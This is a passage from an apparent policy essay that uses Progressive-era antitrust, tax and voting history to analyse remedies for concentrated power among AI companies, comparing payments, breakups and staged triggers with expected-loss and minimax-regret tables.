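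The mergers had a lasting effect on who controlled companies. Cheffins calls the merger wave the most important single event in the process that left American companies with many small shareholders and powerful managers. Berle and Means described the result in 1932. A law meant to restrain private power may have helped move that power from founders to managers whom shareholders could seldom dismiss.

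### The Sherman Act and trade unions

Courts also used the Sherman Act against workers. During the Pullman railway strike of 1894, a federal court relied partly on the Act when it ordered union leaders to stop supporting the strike. Eugene Debs, the union's president, went to prison for disobeying. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 1895 on grounds other than the Act, a few months after it refused to break up the sugar company.

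In 1902 a hatters' union called for a boycott of a non-union hat factory in Danbury, Connecticut. The factory's owner sued the members personally, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that the Sherman Antitrust Act covered such boycotts. The law allowed triple damages, so the workers owed about $250,000, and some faced losing their homes until other unions raised money for them.

An individual hatter could do little about low pay, because the factory could replace him. Hatters gained a check on their employer's power by combining. The Act treated this combination much like an agreement between factory owners to raise prices, so a control remedy weakened people trying to resist domination.

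Congress tried to correct this in the Clayton Act, which declared that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". The Supreme Court read the Act's labour exemption narrowly in 1921, and Congress did not firmly restrict court orders against strikes until 1932. The exemption still generally protects employees rather than independent sellers. If artists and writers jointly set a price for their data, as Vincent and colleagues suggest, AI developers might be able to sue them.

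### Standard Oil after the breakup

The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in May 1911. Standard Oil became 34 companies, and each shareholder received a proportional stake in every one, so John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, received about a quarter of each new company.

Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) gives share prices for three of the largest successors during 1912.

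| Company | January | October | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | $360 | $595 | 65% |
| Standard Oil of New York | $260 | $580 | 123% |
| Standard Oil of Indiana | $3,500 | $9,500 | 171% |

Chernow estimates that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. The breakup was one reason. Americans were also buying cars, which raised demand for petrol, and investors could now see how profitable the individual companies were.

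The breakup failed as a sharing remedy but did more as a control remedy, though slowly. The successors had the same owners and at first mostly kept to their old territories, but their managers no longer needed permission from headquarters in New York. Headquarters had refused to pay for a process that got more petrol from each barrel of crude oil. After the breakup, Standard Oil of Indiana went ahead with it and licensed it to others.

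Taxing Rockefeller's fortune would have required a separate law, and the estate tax Congress passed in 1916 was easy to avoid. Rockefeller gave his son more than $400 million over the next few years, when the country had no gift tax, and left about $26 million when he died in 1937.

### Top incomes and wealth after the reforms

The reforms had not reduced inequality by 1929. *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998* (Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, 2003) estimates top income shares from tax records. The table shows these estimates, which exclude capital gains, alongside the top income tax rate.

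| Year | Share of income going to the top 1 per cent | Top tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 18% | 7% |
| 1920 | 14% | 73% |
| 1929 | 18% | 24% |
| 1945 | 11% | 94% |
| 1973 | 8% | 70% |

The share of income going to the rich fell while Congress taxed them heavily to pay for the First World War, and recovered as Congress cut the rates in the 1920s. Some of that movement may reflect changes in how much of their income rich people reported. The lasting decline began only with the Depression. About 70 per cent of the fall between 1929 and 1973 had happened by 1945.

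Wealth followed a similar path. Wojciech Kopczuk and Saez (2004) used estate tax records to estimate that the richest 1 per cent held close to 40 per cent of the country's wealth in the early decades of the century and 20 to 25 per cent in its last three decades. Most of the fall came during the Depression, the New Deal of the 1930s and the Second World War.

Other economists think the change was smaller. Vincent Geloso and three co-authors (2022) corrected the early tax data and found lower top income shares before the war and a gentler decline. They still place the lasting fall well after 1916, so their revision does not support the claim that the Progressive reforms caused it.

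The Depression and the war destroyed much of the income the rich received from capital. Piketty and Saez suggest that high taxes then prevented them from rebuilding their fortunes. Unions probably mattered too. Their membership rose from roughly a tenth of workers in the early 1930s to about a third by the late 1940s, after Congress protected the right to organise.

The Progressives still deserve some credit. The Supreme Court had struck down an earlier income tax in 1895, and the 1913 amendment removed that obstacle. When war came, Congress could raise the top rate from 7 to 77 per cent in a few years without amending the constitution again, though it might never have wanted to without two world wars.

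### Black Southerners and the limits of reform

While Congress was restraining railways, Southern states were taking the vote away from Black citizens through poll taxes, literacy tests and property requirements. Louisiana adopted a new constitution in 1898, and its number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,300 in 1900. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters and suggested that they seek help from the political branches, in which they had no say.

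Benjamin Tillman, the senator after whom the ban on corporate campaign gifts is named, had led the effort to disenfranchise Black voters in South Carolina. The amendment that introduced direct election of senators extended this exclusion to Senate elections, because it let people vote for senators only if they could vote for their state legislature. Most American women could not vote either until 1920.

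A Black tenant farmer in Louisiana might owe money to a landlord who also owned the local store and influenced the sheriff. Such a farmer faced domination in almost every part of his life, and none of the measures from 1887 to 1916 gave him a way to check the landlord's power. Cheaper railway freight might have raised the price of his cotton, but the landlord could take the difference.

The exclusion of Black Southerners from voting also shaped which reforms were possible. Southern Democrats, whose power depended on white rule, supplied many of the votes for the income tax and the Clayton Act. A control remedy that moves power from companies to voters leaves out people who cannot vote.

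### Which measures depended on others

The income tax also helped control monopoly, though the table of laws does not show this. Before 1913 the federal government relied heavily on tariffs for revenue. The law that created the tax also cut the average duty on taxed imports from about 40 to 27 per cent. If Ahumada-Paras is right that tariffs encouraged mergers, the new tax let the government afford to reduce one cause of monopoly. The effect did not last, because the war disrupted trade and Congress raised tariffs again in 1922.

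The order of events gives only limited support to the idea that reforms to control over government come before taxes on wealth because a legislature that companies can buy will not tax their owners. Congress approved the income tax amendment in 1909, when state legislatures still formally chose senators. Conservative leaders allowed it through because they wanted to avoid an immediate tax and expected too few states to ratify it. They misjudged the states, many of which elected more reform-minded legislatures in 1910.

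The order of remedies mattered more within antitrust law. Congress banned cartels in 1890 but did not pass a law specifically on mergers until 1914, and that law covered only purchases of shares. Companies could still buy a rival's factories until Congress covered those purchases too in 1950. If the 1890 law had clearly covered mergers, the firms in Bittlingmayer's account could not have escaped the ban on cartels by merging.

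American AI developers face a similar choice. They fear that an agreement to slow down would break the Sherman Act. But a company can license a rival's technology and hire its engineers with much less scrutiny, as Nvidia did with Groq. If the law is stricter about agreements than about such deals, it may again favour the arrangement that is harder to undo.

### A railway-style bust in AI

The railway industry became concentrated partly through financial crises. Companies borrowed heavily to build lines ahead of demand. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many companies went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed, as EconoFact recounts. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan later reorganised failed railways into larger systems. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of US track, according to Kshirsagar in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

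Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks AI could follow this pattern. In November, he warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a railway-style bust unless regulators act first. A year earlier, he had said that three companies controlled two-thirds of the computing power for AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025).

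A bust is plausible but not certain. Railway building took 2.24 per cent of American national income a year between 1870 and 1890. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that spending on AI data centres will average 3.63 per cent from 2025 to 2032. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) describes a week in which the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion.

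The largest companies are the most likely to survive. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their AI investment out of profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied more on money from investors (Fortune, 2026). If ten equal cloud providers competed and four failed, a survivor that bought all four would have half the market. American authorities can more easily approve such a purchase when the target would otherwise close and has no better buyer, so merger control may be weakest when the most companies are for sale.

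Kshirsagar also expects concentration after a bust, but for a different reason. A railway track lasted for decades, so a line that went bankrupt after five years could serve farmers for another thirty. He gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, so only companies with a steady income could afford to replace them, and new competitors could not start up cheaply with second-hand ones. Large cloud companies assume longer lives in their accounts, often five or six years. Buildings and power connections last longer still, which is one reason *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet*, in The Indian Express, describes a possible "good bust" that leaves useful equipment for others.

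He adds that railways could not easily take the farmers' gains. They charged by weight and distance, knew little about which farms were profitable, and found it hard to enter farming, so their customers kept many of the benefits even under a monopoly. An AI supplier, however, can see which of its customers' products succeed and launch its own version. A bust in AI could therefore worsen relative decline as well as domination.

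In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Hendrix (2026) discusses Asad Ramzanali's proposals with him. Ramzanali wants lawmakers to prepare for a crash now. They could decide in advance who may buy a failed developer's data centres, and give a public computing cluster the first offer. Without a plan, officials would have to choose within weeks between a powerful buyer and closure.

### Speed, borders and labour's bargaining power

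The Progressives had time to correct their mistakes. They gave the railway commission proper powers after 19 years and rewrote antitrust law after 24. By comparison, ChatGPT had been public for only four years in November 2026. The Standard Oil lawsuit took four and a half years, about as long as the recent Google and Meta cases. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler (2026) consider enforcement after the harm too slow for technology markets, as do Narechania and Sitaraman.

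Borders also matter more for AI companies than they did for railways, which could not move their track to another country to escape an American law. An AI company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. American law can reach all four frontier developers for now, but billions of people who may come to depend on their systems cannot vote in American elections. Like Black Southerners in 1913, they could live under powerful companies regulated by representatives they had no part in electing.

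Workers had power because they could withhold their labour, and AI may remove that power. In 1902 about 147,000 Pennsylvania coal miners stopped work for five months. With winter coming and cities short of fuel, President Theodore Roosevelt pressed the mine owners to accept arbitration, and most miners won a 10 per cent pay rise and a shorter day. They succeeded because nobody else could dig enough coal, but if AI systems and robots could have replaced them, the owners could have waited out the strike.

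War gave workers bargaining power too. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily when they conscripted ordinary people, because it seemed unfair for the rich to profit while others fought. An army of autonomous weapons would need fewer conscripts, which would weaken this case for taxing the rich.

People still control some things that AI companies need. The Indian Express reports that current and incoming governors in nine states have promised or imposed a pause on new data centres, which has stalled 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity. Residents can use such a pause to demand payments, limits on what the companies do, or both. Their leverage is greatest before construction, but a developer blocked in those nine states may build in another state or abroad.

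## Choosing remedies when the diagnosis may be wrong

Residents who can delay a data centre have to decide what to ask for before they know how much power its owner will have over them. If they settle for money and the owner later becomes the main local employer and runs the clinics, they will have little left to bargain with. Governments have the same problem with AI companies, because the evidence that would show whether they are dealing with inequality or domination may arrive only after the easiest time to act.

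### When the distinction changes the decision

Both diagnoses sometimes lead to the same measure. Suppose one company supplies AI to all of a country's hospitals and charges $95 for a task that costs it $20. People worried about relative decline want a second supplier because prices would fall, while those worried about domination want one because a hospital could then leave the first.

Suppose a developer offers every resident $1,000 a year in return for a 20-year exclusive contract to run the country's benefits system. If courts and an independent appeals body could overrule the system's decisions, the offer might be good. If nobody could, signing would give the developer power over every claimant, and residents who came to rely on the $1,000 would find it harder to object. In this case the government has to get the diagnosis right before it signs.

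### An illustrative table of losses

A government that is unsure which diagnosis is right can compare how badly each option would turn out under each one. The losses in this table are illustrative, and a loss of 10 is ten times as bad as a loss of 1. "Separation" includes breakups.

| Option | Loss if the inequality is benign | Loss if there is domination |
|---|---|---|
| Payments only | 1 | 10 |
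| Separation only | 4 | 3 |
| Both at once | 4.5 | 2 |
| Payments and checks now, with a breakup on a trigger | 1.5 | 4 |

Payments alone do worst under domination because the controller keeps his power and can stop paying. Separation is a poor choice when the inequality is benign because it weakens the country's AI for little benefit. Combining separation with payments is slightly worse still in that case, assuming separation shrinks the profits that fund the payments, because the country then runs a second programme with little to distribute.

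The last option is a staged plan in which the government immediately pays people and introduces inexpensive checks, such as audits. It breaks up the company only if the company crosses a threshold set in advance. If the problem is domination, this plan loses 4 instead of 2 because the breakup comes later.

Let *p* be the chance that the problem is domination. The expected loss, which is the average of the two losses weighted by their chances, is 1 + 9*p* for payments alone, 4.5 − 2.5*p* for both remedies, and 1.5 + 2.5*p* for the staged plan. Using both remedies is better than payments alone when *p* is above about 30 per cent. The staged plan is the best of the four options when *p* is between about 8 and 60 per cent. Separation alone is never the best.

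The staged plan also makes a wrong diagnosis less harmful. At *p* = 30 per cent, its expected loss is 2.25. An official who could learn the truth before choosing would expect to lose 1.3, so that knowledge would reduce the expected loss by 0.95. Without the staged plan, the lowest expected loss for an official who didn't know the truth would be 3.7, and learning it would reduce that loss by 2.4.

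These limits depend on the assumed numbers. For example, if doing both lost only 3.5 in the benign case, the staged plan would be best only up to 50 per cent.

### Minimax regret and a trigger that may fail

Officials may be unable to defend any value of *p*. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) argues for the minimax-regret rule, which does not require one. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

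| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if domination | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments only | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Separation only | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both at once | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Staged plan | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, at 2. An official who compared only worst losses could not choose between it and separation alone, because both have a worst loss of 4.

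Under minimax regret, adding a bad option can change the ranking of the others, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. If separation and doing both were the only choices, doing both would rank first, with a largest regret of 0.5 against 1 for separation. Adding the payments-only option puts separation ahead of doing both, 3 against 3.5, even though payments only has the largest regret of all. The staged plan's lead doesn't depend on this effect, but a government using the rule should check that nobody has added bad options to change the ranking.

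A more serious weakness is that the trigger may not fire. Suppose it fires with probability *q*, and the loss if it doesn't is 10, the same as with payments alone. Under domination, the staged plan's expected loss is then 10 − 6*q*, and its regret is 8 − 6*q*. This regret is less than 3, the largest regret of separation alone, only if *q* is more than five sixths, or about 83 per cent.

Reaching that figure is hard because an auditor has to notice the problem, an official has to act, a court has to agree and the company has to comply. If each step is 95 per cent reliable, the trigger works only 81 per cent of the time. Letting more than one body act would help. If two officials each have an independent 60 per cent chance of acting, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one does. But a controller who influences one official may well influence the other.

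The plan can work with a less reliable trigger if the options are judged by expected loss. Even if *q* is only 50 per cent, the plan has the lowest expected loss when the chance of domination is between about 14 and 38 per cent.

The trigger in a staged plan must be much more reliable if domination might be permanent. If the loss from unchecked domination is set at 100 instead of 10, the trigger must work about 99 per cent of the time for the plan to keep its advantage in regret. Much of the disagreement about staged plans is therefore about whether people could recover from domination after the trigger fails.

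### Easterbrook and his critics

Antitrust scholars have argued for forty years about which mistakes last longer. In *Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) wanted the law to minimise the sum of the harm from bad practices that escape punishment, the harm from condemning or discouraging good ones, and the expense of the legal system (as listed in Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook*).

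Judges cannot reliably tell good practices from bad, so they will sometimes condemn good ones and permit bad ones. Easterbrook thought they should lean towards leaving companies alone. A monopolist's high prices eventually attract competitors, who undo a court's mistaken leniency. No similar process removes a mistaken Supreme Court ruling against a practice. Such a ruling also discourages useful conduct by companies outside the case. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, apply this argument to digital markets.

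Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts that courts should weigh the harm that errors cause, but finds the claim that mistaken precedents outlast market power "hard to credit". The Supreme Court abandoned one widely criticised antitrust precedent after seven years and another after ten. By contrast, a study of 81 international cartels found that they lasted more than eight years on average, and many would have lasted longer if antitrust enforcers had not ended 80 per cent of them. Companies such as IBM, Kodak and Xerox stayed dominant for decades.

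Baker cites two precedents, but a 1911 ruling that stopped manufacturers from fixing the retail prices of their goods lasted until 2007. Baker answers that the court had weakened it by 1919, and that scholars still disagree about whether it was wrong. His evidence is enough to reject any general presumption that monopoly disappears sooner than bad rulings do, though it doesn't show that bad rulings always disappear quickly.

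In *Antitrust Error Costs*, Hovenkamp (2022) argues that growing evidence shows American merger policy took a wrong turn in the mid-1980s, and that Easterbrook's framework survives mainly because it benefits companies with high margins. The second claim is about the motives of the framework's supporters, so even if true, it would not show that the framework is wrong.

Because Easterbrook's mechanism works through prices, it is a poor guide to domination. The generous controller pays people instead of overcharging them, so competitors have no high price to undercut and he can stay in place indefinitely.

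### Option value and irreversible decisions

In environmental economics, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions such as whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it cannot undo development. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

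The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. Farming would yield 100 now and 100 later. Keeping the forest would yield 60 now and, with equal chances, either 220 or 20 later. Clearing it therefore yields 200, while committing to preserve it for ever yields 180 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing.

But the country could preserve the forest for now and decide once it knows the forest's later value. It would keep the forest if that value was 220 and clear it for 100 if the value was only 20. Waiting therefore yields 60 now plus an average of 160 later, for a total of 220. That is 20 more than the better of the two immediate commitments, and this difference is the quasi-option value.

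Waiting has this value only if the country learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. In climate policy, the OECD warns, countries may not be able to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse warming, and the damage grows while they wait.

AI policy has the same structure. Someone who worries about losing a successful developer will see delay as the cautious choice, while someone who worries that a controller will become impossible to remove will favor early action for the same reason. Option value supports whichever choice avoids the outcome that cannot be undone.

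The theory also weakens Easterbrook's argument from competition. The OECD quotes Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who count the lost chance to wait as part of the cost of an investment. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck 2005) applies the idea to competition policy. A new chip company may have to spend billions it could never recover, so it has a reason to wait even when the leader's prices are high, and this delay prolongs the monopoly.

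### Which mistake is harder to undo with AI

If a breakup proved unnecessary, the country would not recover the research its AI developers had failed to do in the meantime, but the companies could merge again. AT&T's successors began to do so twelve years after its breakup, once Congress allowed it.

Some remedies that change who controls AI, such as publishing a model's parameters, are harder to reverse than others. A law that gives one president control of every developer may be as hard to undo as a company's dominance, since the president could use their systems to stay in office. The comparison therefore favours remedies that disperse control over those that transfer it intact to someone else.

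Domination that goes undiagnosed can become irreversible because the controller can block the remedy. How soon that might happen is very uncertain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose the capacity to govern as they delegate their work. In the model, they pass a point of no return after 40 to 50 years if the capacity erodes slowly, 15 to 20 years in the baseline case, and 8 to 12 years if it erodes quickly.

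The finding that such a point exists in all three cases is robust only within one model, although the paper treats it as robust. Changing two parameters doesn't test whether institutions would notice the loss and rebuild. Still, the fast case shows how little time there might be. A monopoly lawsuit that takes four or five years to reach a trial decision could use up half of that time, before any appeal.

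Easterbrook's caution is reasonable for competition among AI models, where leaders change within months and customers can leave. It is much less reasonable for a company that is about to run payroll, policing or the courts' own computers. In that case, a mistaken separation wastes money and time, but a mistaken delay could remove the institutions that would correct it.

More information won't always make waiting safer either. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) finds that when failure is permanent and a system is already close to it, more precise information can make collapse more likely, because people act on what they learn. The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a familiar example. The bank announced losses and a plan to raise capital, customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. Similarly, a controller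 who learned from a published audit that he was close to a trigger might act before it fired.

### Measures that help under either diagnosis

Some measures have little downside if the inequality is benign and still help if it is not. Audits are the clearest example, because they also produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile. But a model safety audit will not settle whether the inequality is benign. Auditors would also have to look for signs that it is, such as whether customers who were refused service found another supplier and whether public critics kept their accounts.

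Portability rules let users take their data and connections to another company. This gives users better prices if the problem is inequality and more protection if it is domination. The main risk is to security, since a thief who can impersonate a user could also move that user's data. Portability also doesn't help people who have no other company to switch to.

Non-voting citizen shares spread income but leave a founder's power unchanged. They might also lead the public to oppose a later breakup of the company if it seemed to threaten their dividends. A law creating the shares could prevent this by promising holders a stake in every successor company, as Standard Oil's shareholders got when it was broken up.

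Citizen shares could also gain votes if a company stopped paying dividends or obstructed an audit. Preferred shares on the New York Stock Exchange already work in a similar way. They usually carry no vote, but their holders can generally elect at least two directors if the company misses six quarterly dividends. Somebody independent of both the company and the president would have to cast the citizen shares' votes.

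Rules that expire limit the harm from a mistake. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI policies as provisional and including ways to revise or withdraw them. It also warns that early measures can set a course that is hard to correct later, so a rule may expire too late to restore the earlier situation.

Expiry dates work differently for government powers and for checks on those powers. The American Patriot Act of 2001 gave sixteen surveillance provisions an end date, and by 2006 Congress had made fourteen of them permanent. A law that let independent counsels investigate senior officials lapsed in 1999 because Congress chose not to renew it. In both cases the government ended up with fewer limits.

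An official's emergency authority to direct a company's AI systems should expire unless the legislature renews it, while companies' duty to admit auditors should last until the legislature repeals it. A separation rule is harder to classify because it restrains companies but may also prevent useful combinations. The legislature could review the rule after ten years and leave it in force until a vote to end it, so that a company could not escape the rule by blocking a vote.

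### Triggers set in advance

American banking law has used automatic triggers since 1991. Regulators must restrict a bank as its capital falls below set thresholds, and must generally take it over within 90 days once its tangible capital is 2 per cent of its assets or less. The rule leaves them less room to delay in the hope that a failing bank will recover. But capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, met its capital requirements until the week it failed.

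A trigger for AI remedies should therefore measure dependence before anyone abuses it. A law might apply, for example, when one company handles pay for more than 30 per cent of households and a test shows that moving them elsewhere would take over a month. The company would then have 90 days to transfer enough of the business to an independent owner to fall below the threshold. The law would have to count affiliated companies together, or an owner could stay below the threshold by splitting the business among them.

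The law should also specify who has to go to court. If the transfer goes ahead unless the company persuades a judge to stop it, a slow case no longer automatically protects the company. This raises the risk of an unnecessary breakup, but under the illustrative losses the staged plan can tolerate some false alarms. If a false alarm in the benign case caused a loss of 4.5, the same as using both remedies at once, the trigger could fire wrongly up to half the time before the plan's largest regret rose above 2.

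A transfer in 90 days is possible only with preparation. The company would have to keep its payroll records, staff and software separable from the start, and a second operator would have to rehearse taking over. This preparation is a burden in the benign case, but it also makes the government's willingness to use the trigger more believable, which may discourage a company from approaching it.

### Whether a hedged package is too weak for both problems

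A government that hedges by doing half of each remedy may solve neither problem. Suppose people need $1,000 a month before they can afford to refuse a bad employer. The government gives them $500 and separates half of the essential services from the controller. They still can't afford to refuse, and the controller can still punish critics through the services he kept.

Manski shows when partial measures make sense. A planner who divides similar people between two treatments will give some of them the worse one, but avoids giving it to everyone. Suppose a country has ten provinces with separate AI markets that look alike to officials. If it orders separation in eight and relies on payments in the other two, its average regret is 2.4 whichever diagnosis is right. If it orders separation in all ten, its average regret could be as high as 3.

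That calculation works only if each province's loss is independent of the others. It fails if a controller left in place in two provinces could use them to regain the other eight. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that no single policy rebalances power, and that governments should combine several and watch whether companies find ways around them. They also warn that trying to design a perfect balance in advance risks brittle failure. Their argument supports using several measures, but each still has to be strong enough to work.

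The staged plan provides full payments now and a full breakup later if the trigger fires, so neither remedy is halved. Its weakness is political, because residents would enjoy the payments every month while the company had years to lobby against the breakup.

Congress has disabled automatic measures before. A 1997 law required automatic cuts to doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, whenever spending grew too fast. One cut took effect in 2002, but Congress then blocked cuts 17 times and repealed the formula behind them in 2015. An AI trigger might take effect more often because it would affect one company instead of every doctor. If it worked only once in 18 attempts, the staged plan would lose about 9.7 under domination, only slightly less than payments alone. A government that doubts its successors would use the trigger should separate the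 essential services first, while it still can.
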